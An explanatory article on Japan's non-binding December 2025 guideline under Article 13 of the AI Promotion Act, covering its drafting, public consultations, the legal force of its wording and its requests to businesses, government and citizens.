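# Japan's Article 13 guideline on the appropriate development and use of AI

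## The 2025 AI Act and what its Article 13 requires

Japan's Guideline on the appropriate development and use of artificial intelligence (AI) is a non-binding government document for everyone who builds, sells or uses AI systems. Its Japanese title, 人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針, translates roughly as "guideline for ensuring the appropriateness of research, development and utilization of AI-related technology". The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters, a Cabinet body chaired by the Prime Minister and including every minister, adopted it on 19 December 2025 under Article 13 of Act No. 53 of 2025. This Act, Japan's first statute on AI, sets out how the state is to promote the development and use of the technology. It is often called the AI Promotion Act, and is referred to here as the AI Act.

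Japan's AI Act imposes no fines, unlike the EU AI Act, which attaches duties and fines to particular kinds of AI system. The Diet, Japan's parliament, left the details of proper conduct to guidelines, so companies in Japan and abroad have to read those to learn what the Japanese government expects. The guideline's legal weight is still an open question, as the government began preparing binding duties for providers of advanced AI in 2026.

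### Voluntary guidance before the Act

For years Japanese ministries had dealt with AI through soft law, meaning official guidance that sets expectations without legal duties or penalties. Iino (飯野, 2024), in *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a set of economy ministry slides, traces this guidance back to guidelines on AI development that the communications ministry issued in July 2017. In the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, issued in March 2019, the Cabinet Office wrote that AI would bring society great benefits, but that people had to develop and introduce it properly because its effects would be so large. Further ministry guidelines covered the use of AI (August 2019) and its governance inside companies (version 1.1, January 2022). In April 2024 the communications and economy ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business, a detailed, non-binding guide for companies.

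Japan also worked on the same questions internationally, launching the Hiroshima AI Process as G7 president in 2023. That December, the seven governments published a policy framework that includes guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. A voluntary framework for developers to report how they apply the code came later. Article 13 is based on this work, none of which is legally binding.

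### Why the government wrote a promotion law

Although the government could have published another guideline without a statute, the Cabinet Office (内閣府) outline of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案） 概要*, gives two of the government's reasons for legislating. The first is that Japan lagged in AI investment and use. Private investment in AI was about $0.7 billion in 2023, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States, and 9% of individuals used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans and 56% of Chinese. The second is that the public was uneasy about AI. Only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% wanted regulation, the highest share among the four countries compared.

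In January 2025 the Cabinet Office linked these two problems in *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), a paper for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The paper is the best guide to the drafters' intentions. It argues that fear of misuse keeps people away from AI, so measures against misuse also promote use. It cites a 2024 opinion poll in which about 80% of people who had used AI felt more hope than worry about its spread, while about 70% of those who had never used it felt more worry than hope. The poll is consistent with the argument but does not prove it, since people may avoid AI because they fear it or fear it because they have never tried it. The argument does explain why a law whose title and purpose clause concern promotion includes a provision on proper conduct.

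The drafters considered existing statutes inadequate. The Basic Act on Science, Technology and Innovation deals with research, and the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society deals with the use of information, but neither covers the whole process from research to finished product or has provisions on national security. The drafters used a 2014 law on health and medical strategy as their model because it covers both research and practical use.

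Meanwhile, a study group on AI legislation and the AI Strategy Council, a council of experts, were finishing an interim report, *中間とりまとめ*. They released a draft on 26 December 2024, according to the chronology in Fukuoka (福岡, 2025), *AI新法を読み解く*, and completed the report on 4 February 2025. The draft recommended respecting businesses' initiative and limiting legal regulation to problems that companies could not be expected to solve alone.

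The consultation on that draft drew 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, according to the council and study group's secretariat in *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025). Individuals wrote most often about the choice between statute and soft law, and the secretariat listed a law with penalties and compulsory disclosure of training data among their main demands. Companies and industry bodies worried more that investigations and certification would become a burden, and asked for rules that matched those of other countries. Respondents were self-selected and many were concerned with copyright, so the comments are weak evidence of Japanese opinion at large. JEITA, the electronics industry association, objected to the draft's reliance on Japanese firms' strong habit of legal compliance, pointing out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI in use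 in Japan.

The secretariat responded to the calls for penalties by adding a passage about a guideline to the report, among other changes. The passage said the government would consider a guideline under which developers would work to reduce inappropriate outputs and share information about their systems and the risks, with support for suitable transparency about training data. The Cabinet Office had already drafted an article on guidelines by January, so the idea did not originate with the comments, but they did contribute some of its content.

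The Cabinet sent the bill to the Diet on 28 February 2025. The Upper House passed it by majority vote on 28 May, as The Japan News reported in *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). According to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, it was promulgated and partly took effect on 4 June, then took full effect on 1 September. The September date mattered for the Guideline because the provisions on the Strategic Headquarters took effect only then.

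The Act has 28 articles in four chapters. Articles 1 to 10 set out the purpose, the principles and the responsibilities of each group in society. Articles 11 to 17, including Article 13, list basic measures for the state to take. Article 18 provides for the AI Basic Plan, the government's overall plan for AI policy, and the remaining articles establish the Strategic Headquarters. The Prime Minister heads the Headquarters, with the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a minister for AI strategy as deputies. It drafts the Basic Plan and coordinates other important AI measures across ministries.

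### The wording of Article 13

Article 13 is a single sentence. In Japanese Law Translation's English version of *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), it requires the national government to draw up guidelines "in accordance with the purport of the international norms" and take any further steps needed for appropriate research, development and use of AI. It does not mention companies, universities or citizens, and it does not require anyone to follow the guidelines.

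Article 13 also specifies no deadline, topics or procedure. Article 18 requires a Cabinet decision on the Basic Plan and prompt publication. The Headquarters could therefore adopt the Guideline on its own authority, while the Basic Plan had to go to the Cabinet, which it did four days later.

"Purport" translates 趣旨. The Cabinet Office told the Bureau that the term covers more than the gist of a norm, and that guidelines should also serve the purposes for which governments agreed to the norm. The state must therefore follow the aims of the Hiroshima texts but need not copy them clause by clause.

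The word "norms" (規範) caused more difficulty, because the Bureau asked whether it suited the Hiroshima principles and code of conduct. The Cabinet Office's written reply of 20 January, *ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), gave several reasons for using it. The term would also cover norms that Japan helps to write in future and treaties that are relevant to AI without being about it, such as those on intellectual property. The official Japanese name of the Hiroshima code already contains the word. The 2021 digital society law uses similar language for instruments such as the OECD's AI principles, which the Foreign Ministry confirmed are not legally binding. The drafters concluded that "norm" can have a broad meaning in a statute that sets directions for policy. Article 13 therefore ties the Guideline to a standard that changes when the international texts change, without the Diet having to amend anything.

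The Cabinet Office used "guidelines" to mean documents that point out, at home and abroad, what everyone involved with AI should bear in mind. It named the AI Guidelines for Business as an existing example aimed at domestic companies and left room for new ones. It reasoned that existing international norms do not call for governments to compel their citizens, so Japan could properly respond with guidelines that have no compulsory force. The Cabinet Office's drafting paper does not bind a court, but it is good evidence of what the government intended because Article 13 passed into law word for word as it stood in the January draft.

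The Act never defines "appropriate" (適正). The nearest thing to a definition is Article 3(4), one of the basic principles, and it works by describing the opposite. AI research, development or use for wrongful purposes or by inappropriate methods could encourage crime, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement and other harm to people's lives and rights. Measures to secure transparency, and other necessary measures, must therefore follow. The Cabinet Office illustrated the two kinds of fault at both stages:

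| | Wrongful purpose | Inappropriate method |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Training a model on virus-writing data so that amateurs can produce malware | Knowingly leaving a pirate site in the training data and neglecting safeguards against near-copies |
| Use | Synthesising another person's voice for a fraud | An employee entering customers' data or trade secrets without knowing who will receive them |

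Other laws may already cover the conduct in most of these examples. The careless employee is closest to what a guideline usually addresses, since there is no criminal intent and better habits would prevent the harm. The drafters had in mind transparency measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and telling the people affected how developers collect data. Article 3(4) is a principle for public policy and does not itself require companies to take these measures. Article 4 makes the state responsible for carrying out such principles.

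### Whether business has to follow the Guideline

If the Guideline legally binds companies at all, it does so through Article 7. That article applies to "utilization business operators", the Act's term for anyone who develops or provides AI products or services, or uses AI in business. They are to endeavour to use AI actively, and they "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments carry out under the Act. Research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8) need only endeavour to cooperate. The Japanese text uses しなければならない (a duty) for businesses and 努めるものとする (a duty of effort) for the others.

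The Bureau asked the reason for the stronger verb. The Cabinet Office replied on 20 January that businesses expect to profit from a technology that can also foster crime, data leaks and infringement, and so may have a responsibility to cooperate with measures for its proper use. In its main paper, the office had justified the duty by the role of business in putting research to use in society, a reason that concerns promotion. The reply connects the duty to appropriateness, which is the subject of Article 13.

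Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with measures of the national government. The Guideline is such a measure, so it is arguably binding in the sense that businesses must cooperate with it. But a duty to cooperate with a policy is looser than a duty to comply with every recommendation in it, and the Act does not spell out what cooperation involves. Treating each recommendation as a legal duty would also contradict the drafters, who told the Bureau that the guidelines could do without compulsory force. The more plausible reading is that Article 7 forbids a company to disregard the Guideline but leaves open how the company acts on it.

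Nakayama (中山, 2025), in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題*, calls the Act a basic law in which Article 7 is in substance the only provision that puts duties on business, with no penalty for breaking them. Nakayama doubts that this light regulation is purely good for industry, because firms may innovate less if they cannot tell what the law allows or who is liable when an AI product injures someone. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a law-firm summary, describes the Guideline as a non-binding reference for anyone doing AI business in Japan. It adds that Diet discussions made clear that the government expects the Act to apply to foreign companies too.

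Under Article 16, the government may contact a company that ignores the Guideline. The article directs the government to gather information on AI trends, analyse cases in which wrongful or inappropriate AI use has infringed people's rights, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, it is to give guidance, advice and information to businesses and others, and take "other necessary measures". The article gives it no power to enter premises, demand documents or order a change. Article 25 allows the Headquarters to request cooperation from private parties when it has a particular need, but the request is not binding. Companies remain subject to the Penal Code, copyright law and the statutes for their own industries, and a firm that disregards the Guideline may well break one of those.

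Chambers states that under Article 16 the government may publish the name of a business that violates its obligations. *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り*, published by the news agency Jiji (時事通信) on 20 January 2025, reported that the government planned to let the state investigate malicious cases and name the businesses responsible, without penalties or improvement orders. The enacted article, however, does not mention names, and it refers to the results of a study rather than a breach of duty. When the Cabinet Office explained the article to the Bureau, it described public warnings about cases that might infringe rights and reviews of existing systems. Naming a firm to warn its users could count as providing information under the article, but naming it as a punishment would be much harder to justify on that wording. The Act thus contains no express power to name offenders, and any such step would depend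 on how broadly the government reads its general terms.

The Diet committees that examined the bill noticed this gap, and each attached a supplementary resolution (*附帯決議*), a list of requests to the government that has no force of law. The Lower House Cabinet Committee (衆議院内閣委員会), in its resolution of 24 April 2025, asked the government to protect trade secrets and avoid heavy disclosure demands. The same item asked for effective measures against businesses that reject guidance or advice on matters of serious risk. The Upper House Cabinet Committee (参議院内閣委員会), in its resolution of 27 May, also asked for effective measures, but it did not limit the request to serious risk and it included overseas companies. Neither resolution mentions publishing names. The requests suggest that members did not think Article 16 already dealt adequately with uncooperative firms.

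Both committees also told the government to keep the Act, the Basic Plan and the guidelines under constant review, and to weigh the benefits of AI as well as its risks when writing them. They said the government should consider regulation graded by risk if new dangers emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. The Act's supplementary provisions also require the government to review how the law is working and act on what it finds.

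## How the Guideline was drafted alongside the AI Basic Plan, September to December 2025

The expert panel that advises the Strategic Headquarters first met on 19 September 2025, less than three weeks after the Act took full effect, and the Headquarters adopted the Guideline three months later, on 19 December. Article 13 sets no deadline, so the government chose the year-end target itself. The same officials, panel and ministers wrote the first AI Basic Plan over the same months.

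On 21 November, the Headquarters settled a skeleton (骨子) of the Guideline, a nine-page outline in bullet points. The Cabinet Office opened it to public comment that day and closed the consultation on 27 November. Each comment had to be in Japanese and no longer than 400 characters, including reasons. The Cabinet Office received 352 comments, 54 from organisations and 298 from individuals. A parallel consultation on the skeleton of the Basic Plan received 603 comments, 171 of them from organisations.

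The full draft went to the expert panel on 5 December, and the second consultation ran from that day until 11 December. The Cabinet Office received 377 comments, 69 from organisations and 308 from individuals. Comments on the general principles fell from 136 in the first consultation to 99, while those on the part addressed to businesses and research institutes rose from 99 to 142.

Each consultation lasted a week, and groups that agreed on little else complained that this was too short. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business association, asked for a month. The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association (日本新聞協会) called the short period extremely regrettable and doubted that the government meant to respect public opinion. A commenter in the second round argued that haste would skew the results, since individuals with strong views about their rights can respond immediately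 while AI companies need internal approval. The Cabinet Office replied that it had set the length to meet the year-end target and had held two rounds to consult as carefully as time allowed, but this does not show that the hurry was necessary.

The eleven panel members who attended the meeting of 5 December were academics, lawyers, company executives and the head of the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government's centre for evaluating AI systems. Commenters on the skeleton had asked for seats for content owners, performers and creators, but none of the eleven came from a newspaper or creators' organisation. According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the members talked mostly about the Basic Plan. When they discussed the Guideline, they were more concerned with whether it would work than with its wording. Naoto Ikegai, a law professor, said it needed publicity, a link to government procurement,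 continuous monitoring of how far businesses followed it, and a clear relationship with the government's investigations under Article 16. Akiko Murakami, the head of AISI, warned that without concrete measures it would end as empty talk. The panel then left the final handling of both documents to its chair, Yutaka Matsuo, on the same day that the public first saw the full draft.

### What changed between skeleton, draft and final text

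One commenter in the second round welcomed three improvements in the draft: stronger transparency about the source of training data, technical measures for identifying AI output, and clearer involvement of stakeholders. The commenter said these matched requests made in the first round. A comparison of the documents fully supports the point about technical measures and partly supports the other two.

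| Subject | Skeleton, 21 November | Draft, 5 December | Final text, 19 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Businesses explain it within a reasonable range | Same, with footnotes on showing sources, handling disclosure requests and protecting trade secrets | Same, with one footnote that asks for disclosure as far as possible |
| Identifying AI output | No provision | Businesses try to develop techniques such as watermarks and use them as needed | Same, with provenance management as a further example |
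| Stakeholders | Stakeholders take an active part in AI governance | Same, with a footnote on who they are and a new request for continuing communication with data owners | Same |
| Returning profits to data owners | All developers and providers try to find ways | Only those whose AI has great social influence do so | Same |
| Human decisions | People make the decisions when using AI | People decide the scope and conditions of AI use | Same |

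The Cabinet Office's skeleton did not mention techniques for identifying AI output, so the draft's passage on them was new. The skeleton already included a request for businesses to explain where their training data came from, and it listed stakeholder involvement among its basic policies. The draft added detail on both. It also narrowed the skeleton's request on sharing profits with data owners, a change the commenter did not mention.

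The Cabinet Office's replies show that several smaller changes came directly from comments. After one person objected that people would become a bottleneck if they had to make every decision, the draft asked people to decide only where and on what terms to use AI. Another commenter and the Japan Association of New Economy pointed out that companies seldom build AI governance from nothing, and a new footnote said that existing processes for IT systems could be useful. The skeleton had expected citizens to understand how AI generates its output, but the draft dropped this after a commenter called it unrealistic. In the second round, a commenter asked for it back, arguing that people who knew how developers had gathered the data could refuse to use the product. The office replied that readers might have taken the original wording to mean that ordinary users were expected to master the technology.

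### Whether labelling should be compulsory

False images and videos caused the most alarm in the first consultation. Commenters described a town whose official account had warned residents about a bear after someone posted an AI-generated picture of one. They feared that people would hesitate when a real bear or a disaster came, and asked for compulsory labels and penalties for deepfakes. The government responded with the new passage on identification techniques, in which it asked businesses to implement them "as needed" (必要に応じて).

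Those words drew the most criticism in the second round. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck off Aomori on 8 December, during the consultation, and one commenter cited reports that a fake news video about it had been played more than 20,000 times on TikTok. The commenter argued that hidden watermarks are useless in an emergency and that people, especially older people, need a mark they can recognise at a glance. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, questioned whether the government should introduce a request for watermarks through so short a consultation. Other commenters wanted wording closer to the Hiroshima AI Process, whose principles refer to content authentication and provenance in general without singling out one technique.

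The Cabinet Office added provenance management (records of where content came from and how it has changed) to the examples and kept the words "as needed". It replied that efforts by businesses should come first, and that the government would study actual harm and keep its approach under review. The Guideline cannot impose a duty to label, which would have needed a statute. The government could still have recommended visible labels, but it did not take up that part of the argument. A provider can follow the clause by embedding a signal that only software can read.

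### Training data and the people who own it

Rights holders wanted an effective remedy for the use of their work as training data, while AI businesses wanted to avoid one that would be unmanageable. The newspaper association had repeatedly asked AI companies to obtain permission before using news content. In its November comment, it said that services had kept growing without improvement, that some operators ignored technical measures meant to keep them out, and that new legislation was urgent. It doubted that many companies, especially foreign ones, would be transparent voluntarily. Individual creators asked for a system of prior consent or at least a right to refuse.

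One commenter on the other side wrote that large models learn from billions of data sources, and that finding and negotiating with thousands of rights holders would cost far more than the research was worth. The commenter argued that only established firms that could afford licences would then be able to build AI, and that newcomers and open-source projects would drop out. Others argued that datasets may contain trade secrets, and that compulsory disclosure would conflict with the copyright exceptions that allow AI training.

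The Cabinet Office told the first of these commenters that the Guideline was meant to improve the environment for everyone without holding back innovation, not to promote compulsory licensing. No version of the text had required licences, so the objection about cost applied more to rights holders' requests than to the government's text. The Guideline did not require rights holders' prior consent or give them a right to refuse.

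The dispute did change footnote 18 of the draft, which had asked businesses to show the websites or other information on which an AI's output relied. If someone requested disclosure of training data, businesses were to judge whether disclosure was necessary and respond appropriately. The newspaper association replied that the meaning of "appropriately" was unclear and that businesses should not be the ones to judge necessity. The Japan Association of New Economy thought the footnote demanded too much of businesses, because it narrowed the discretion that the main text gave them to explain their data within a reasonable range. Another commenter could find no Japanese law or international agreement that called for such disclosure.

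The government merged footnote 18 with footnote 17, which dealt with the meaning of "reasonable range" and the protection of trade secrets. It cited this edit in its replies to both camps, but the new wording favours rights holders. In the Cabinet Office's final text, it is "desirable" for businesses to meet disclosure requests as far as possible. Even where the data are a trade secret, or nobody can trace an output to particular training data, the government expects businesses to consider and discuss the request sincerely first. The government also removed the draft's assurance that it would have regard for trade secrets. Companies had obtained that assurance in the first round by citing the Diet's supplementary resolution. The gain for rights holders is small, because they cannot use a footnote in a non-binding document to force a company to answer.

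On profits, the association asked the government to tell every AI business to put measures in place. In the final text, the government still asks only the most influential businesses to try. It made one change to the clause. After a commenter pointed out that medical and scientific data matter too, it added the character 等 ("and others") to show that the clause was not only about the creative industries.

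A government panel on intellectual property was also working on this dispute. On 17 November it discussed a voluntary guideline on transparency, and one member worried that Japanese firms would comply while the largest foreign platforms ignored it or offered explanations to avoid complying. A draft code on intellectual property and transparency adopted a "comply or explain" approach, under which a company either follows a principle or explains why it does not. Ikegai asked that the results of the intellectual property work feed quickly into the Guideline.

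### Clearer standards, and law before literacy

Businesses and individuals complained that the text was vague. One company feared that abstract requirements would make firms overcautious and slow the adoption of AI, and it asked for concrete risk categories and measures. An individual asked what "reasonable range" meant in the clause on accountability. The Cabinet Office answered that this depended on each party's role and the risk of its products, and had to be judged case by case. That is consistent with the decision, already made in the skeleton, not to set a single definition or absolute level of appropriateness. But it means a company can't know in advance whether it has done enough. Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC raised this problem in the panel and suggested that companies needed some benefit for demonstrating good practice, such as a scheme that recognised their voluntary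 disclosures.

The Japan Association of New Economy also wanted lighter expectations for companies that only provide AI services, many of which are small and have little control over the underlying model. The final text still groups developers and providers together, although it lets everyone adjust their response to their size, position and risk. The association also objected to a footnote promising a future list of norms on the Cabinet Office website, because it could not comment on a list that did not exist, but the final Guideline still contains the promise.

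Another commenter thought the draft left out companies that merely use AI in their work, since the sentence introducing businesses' duties mentions only those that develop or provide AI products and services. The Cabinet Office replied that business users were included, because a footnote refers to the Act's full definition of a utilization business operator. The reply shows the government's intent, but it is hard to reconcile with the sentence, which the Headquarters did not change.

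Individuals submitted 47 of the 48 second-round comments on the part addressed to citizens. Many of them resented being asked for literacy and responsibility while the makers of AI faced so few legal duties. Some argued that education does not stop people who intend to deceive. One asked how citizens could follow the draft's instruction to obey the law when there was hardly any law on AI, and another proposed a licence like the one for driving. In its replies, the government pointed to the passages in which businesses were asked to prevent misuse and the state to raise literacy. In the first round, the Cabinet Office had answered more fully that it would rely mainly on existing laws, investigate new risks and malicious cases, and act with the ministries concerned where necessary.

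Murakami defended this order in the panel, arguing that the government should first strengthen guidelines and give companies and the public clear direction, while also considering changes to the law. This argument is stronger for careless users than for fraudsters, whom a guideline is unlikely to influence. For fraudsters, the government's case therefore depends on how well existing criminal law works, which the consultation replies did not examine.

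### How the Guideline fits into the Basic Plan

Article 18 of the Act requires the government to draw up the Basic Plan in light of the "basic measures". These include the state's preparation of guidelines under Article 13, as well as other tasks such as research support and education. The Act does not make either the plan or the guideline subordinate to the other.

The December draft of the plan, published by the Cabinet Office, covers the Guideline in its section on AI governance. Under the draft, the state will present its basic thinking to encourage voluntary action by citizens and businesses. With that thinking as a starting point, the government is to strengthen AISI, evaluate AI models, investigate risks and take the necessary measures. The "guideline based on Article 13" is one of the specific actions listed. It is meant to encourage businesses to ensure appropriateness voluntarily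 and to help public bodies use AI smoothly and properly. The Cabinet Office leads this work with the communications and economy ministries, and they are to prepare the Guideline and other guidance and make them widely known.

Other items in the draft plan add measures that the Guideline lacks. The Guideline asks companies to develop ways of identifying AI output, and the plan promises government support for such technology. The Guideline also asks influential companies to look for ways to share profits, and the plan calls for guidelines on paying content holders. The Japan Association of New Economy noted that the plan also covered AI infrastructure and specialist training and asked for matching items in the Guideline, but the Headquarters left infrastructure to the plan.

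The Cabinet Office relied on this division when it answered comments on the plan's skeleton. It told people worried about deepfakes or copyright that it would bear their views in mind in future policy, including the Guideline then in preparation. It gave the same answer to someone who asked for safeguards on military AI, such as leaving the final decision to a human and protecting against loss of control. The finished Guideline has no provision specific to defence.

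The government also follows up on the two documents differently. Under the draft plan, the Headquarters checks progress on the plan with advice from the expert panel, and the government revises the plan every year for the time being. The government is to review the Guideline flexibly and continuously, with no fixed interval. The action listed in the plan is to prepare and publicise the Guideline, so officials could report success once they had distributed it, whether or not companies followed it. The monitoring that Ikegai asked for would have to cover more than distribution.

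The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December, according to Chambers, whereas the Guideline is only a decision of the Headquarters. The political difference is slight, because the same ministers sit in both bodies. A Cabinet decision commits the whole government to a programme, and the plan assigns each action to particular ministries. But a Cabinet decision does not by itself create duties for private companies, so the plan's mention of the Guideline does not make the Guideline binding on them. The practical difference is that the Headquarters can amend the Guideline on its own authority, whereas replacing the plan in July 2026 required another Cabinet decision, as the law firm One Asia Lawyers notes.

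## What the Guideline of 19 December 2025 asks of each group

The adopted Guideline is nine pages long and has 20 footnotes, which contain much of the practical detail. Part 1 applies to everyone with responsibilities under the AI Act: the national government, local governments, research institutes, utilization business operators and citizens. Part 2 is for businesses and research institutes, Part 3 for national and local government, and Part 4 for citizens. The official English version, the Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025), is a provisional translation. It includes a note referring readers to the Japanese for accuracy, which matters because the English makes some requests look stronger or weaker than they are.

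### How strong the wording is

Part 1 opens by asking all groups to understand the elements of appropriateness and to respond at a suitable level. The English translation uses "invited to" for the first request and "required to" for the second, but the Cabinet Office's Japanese text uses the same verb, 求められる, for both. The verb expresses an expectation, not a legal requirement. The word "required" in Part 3, on AI literacy, also translates this verb.

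The English translation uses "should" and "shall" where the Japanese makes no distinction. In the English, businesses "should" address the five matters in Part 2 and research institutes "shall" address them, so a foreign lawyer might conclude that a university has a stricter duty than a company. The Japanese uses the same plain verb, 取り組む ("address"), for both. The Guideline never uses しなければならない ("must"), the form that creates the duty to cooperate in Article 7 of the Act.

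The Japanese does have real differences in strength:

| Japanese | Official English | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verb, such as 取り組む or 策定する | "should", "shall" | Drawing up a business continuity plan | A direct request without a word for duty |
| 努める | "strive", "endeavor" | Developing watermarks; sharing profits with data holders | Asks for effort, not a result |
| 望ましい | "desirable" | Outside testing; disclosing training data on request | A recommendation |
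| 期待される | "expected" | Discussing a request that involves trade secrets | A hope about how companies will behave |
| 必要に応じて | "as necessary" | Putting watermarks into use | Leaves the decision to the company |

The softer wording is concentrated on labelling, training data and profits, which were the most disputed subjects in the consultations.

### Elements and policies for everyone

Part 1 also gives the government's reasons for not setting a single standard of appropriateness. AI brings technical risks such as hallucination (plausible but false output), social risks such as discrimination, excessive dependence and job insecurity, and national security risks such as cyberattacks. These risks change as the technology advances, unknown ones may appear, and society's tolerance of them may change. The Headquarters therefore wants each group to act on its own initiative, according to the purpose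 of its AI and its own role in society. This is a good argument against one fixed standard for every system, but a weaker one against minimum standards for particular uses, because the government could revise those as the risks changed.

In place of a standard, the Headquarters lists ten elements to consider:

- human-centricity: respect dignity and rights, obey the law, spread the benefits of AI widely, and have people make the final decision on where and on what terms to use it
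- fairness: avoid causing or worsening unjust prejudice and discrimination
- safety: prevent the use of AI from harming life, body or property
- transparency: disclose information and allow later checks, as far as is necessary and technically possible
- accountability: make clear who is responsible, and set up ways to meet that responsibility within reason
- security: reduce the risk that tampering will make AI misbehave or stop
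- privacy and personal information: protect data according to its importance and obey data protection law
- fair competition: avoid unfair dealing, such as improper data collection, by those who control AI resources
- AI literacy: learn enough to gain the benefits and limit the risks, and keep a sense of ethics
- innovation: support sustainable innovation, develop AI for social problems and remove obstacles to its use

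The last element means that appropriateness includes promoting AI as well as restraining it. The Headquarters does not rank the ten elements, so companies have to resolve conflicts between them on their own, for example when publishing the details of a safety filter would help people evade it. A footnote extends safety to freedom and honour, which deepfake threats and defamation can harm. The Cabinet Office added this after a commenter asked it to follow the Penal Code and include defamation.

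The elements draw on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of 2019. One commenter thought those principles needed updating because generative AI and newer guidelines had appeared since then. The Cabinet Office replied that it would bear this in mind and pointed to the Guideline's provision for continuing review.

Part 1 ends with four basic policies. Under one of these, the risk-based approach, each group assesses the risks of its AI and matches its measures to the likely impact in the field concerned. According to a footnote, it is desirable to combine internal tests with independent outside ones, including red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. The Cabinet Office told a commenter who had read the footnote as mainly about security that it covers every kind of risk, including unfairness.

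The policy on stakeholders calls on people affected by AI to take an active part in governing it. They include data holders and people not directly involved with a system. However, the Guideline gives them no right to be consulted, so their part depends largely on companies' willingness to listen. The policy on life-cycle governance is to keep risk acceptable to stakeholders at every stage from research to everyday use. Agile response means repeating a cycle of planning, acting, checking and improving, because AI changes quickly and is hard to predict or explain.

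### Five matters for businesses and research institutes

Part 2 applies to both Japanese and overseas businesses. It applies to research institutes only when they provide others with AI they have developed, so an institute that keeps a model for its own experiments has only Part 1 to consider, however capable the model is. A footnote adds that the state will respect the autonomy of university researchers.

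Both groups are to use other documents when addressing the five matters. These documents include international norms such as the Hiroshima AI Process texts, international standards, and, in the English version, "other domestic guidelines". The Japanese version does not contain the word "domestic", and the footnote refers to a forthcoming list of both Japanese and foreign documents.

Governance is the broadest of the five matters. The Guideline asks organisations to set up, run and keep improving processes for finding, assessing and dealing with risks, from design to use. Its examples are monitoring that involves senior management, suitable disclosure and staff training. The aim is to keep risks at an acceptable level while maximising benefits. The Cabinet Office added the reference to benefits after a commenter warned that companies might otherwise think governance meant only reducing risk.

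A footnote suggests two ways to organise this work: the Hiroshima reporting framework, which 24 organisations had used by December 2025, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in an organisation. A management standard covers how a company works, so meeting it does not show that a particular model is safe. The Headquarters expects companies that publicise such efforts to become more valuable and competitive. The law firm Clifford Chance describes another incentive in its briefing *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026): after an AI incident, having followed the Guideline would count in directors' favour when others assess whether they had done their duty. This is a forecast, since the firm cites no court decision.

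On transparency, the guideline asks businesses and institutes to explain, within reason, where their training data came from and what their systems generate, including how they protect intellectual property and privacy. It also asks them to tell users how the AI works, what its limits are, which uses they prohibit, how they collect training data and how far to trust the output. A footnote adds that they should warn users against uses that could cause discrimination in hiring or staff appraisal, and give them a contact point for questions.

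The footnote that the Cabinet Office rewrote after the second consultation covers requests to disclose training data, including trade secrets. It also asks companies to display the websites or other information on which an output relied. This differs from disclosing training data, because a chatbot that searches the web can list the pages it retrieved without revealing which works its developers used to train it.

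On safety, companies are to assess and counter the risk that people will use their AI for cyberattacks, fraud and other illegal acts. They are also to use the latest technology to suppress hallucinations, discriminatory content, false information and sexually altered images, and to prevent malfunctions. The passage on watermarks, provenance records and APIs (interfaces through which programs exchange data) is about ways to tell whether AI made something. Clifford Chance presents these techniques as ways to prevent inappropriate output. This could mislead its clients, because adding a watermark alone does not meet the request to suppress harmful output.

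The guideline asks both operators of AI systems and service providers to draw up business continuity plans, which set out in advance how to limit damage and restore service when an AI system fails. Clifford Chance writes that organisations "should consider" such plans, but the Japanese text uses the unqualified verb 策定する ("draw up"). One commenter asked for sample contents and a guide to the size of business that needs a plan. The Cabinet Office answered that plans matter whatever the sector or size, and the final text includes neither sample contents nor a size guide. However, the Cabinet Office's one-page overview of the draft lists only four matters for businesses, and continuity is not among them.

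The fifth matter is consideration for people who hold data, including intellectual property. Businesses are to keep communicating with them about proper use of the data. The English version uses "strive" here, but the Japanese uses an ordinary phrase for communicating (コミュニケーションを図る). It reserves 努める ("to make an effort") for the request about sharing profits, which applies only to businesses whose AI has great social influence.

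### A foreign image generator in Japan

Suppose a company based abroad has trained its own image model and offers it to the Japanese public through a paid app. Part 2 applies to the company even if it has no office in Japan, because the footnote on overseas businesses makes no exception for companies without one.

For governance, the company would make a senior manager responsible, list the risks of the app and arrange tests, ideally including some by outsiders. It could extend its existing procedures for IT systems, which a footnote calls useful. It would have to decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable. Part 1 refers to a level acceptable to stakeholders, but a photographer, a paying user and a person who appears in a fake picture are unlikely to agree on what that level is.

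For transparency, the company would explain where its training images came from, publish its rules of use and give a contact address. If an illustrator asked whether her drawings were among the training images, the company should answer as far as possible. If it regards the dataset as a trade secret, it should still consider her request and talk to her. It could then refuse, and the Guideline gives her no deadline and no way to appeal. The Guideline's request to display sources would apply only if the app looked up material online to make a picture.

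For safety, the company would consider how people might use the app for fraud, false news or sexual images of real people, and then restrict what it produces. In January 2026, for example, after widespread criticism, Elon Musk's company xAI blocked its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Japan's AI minister had also asked X Corp for immediate improvements, according to The Vibes' *Japan launches probe into X's AI service Grok over inappropriate image concerns* (2026). The Guideline names sexually altered images as an inappropriate output, so the company behind the app could not easily claim to be unaware of the problem. But it would choose its own filters, and decide whether a watermark was necessary and whether it should be visible.

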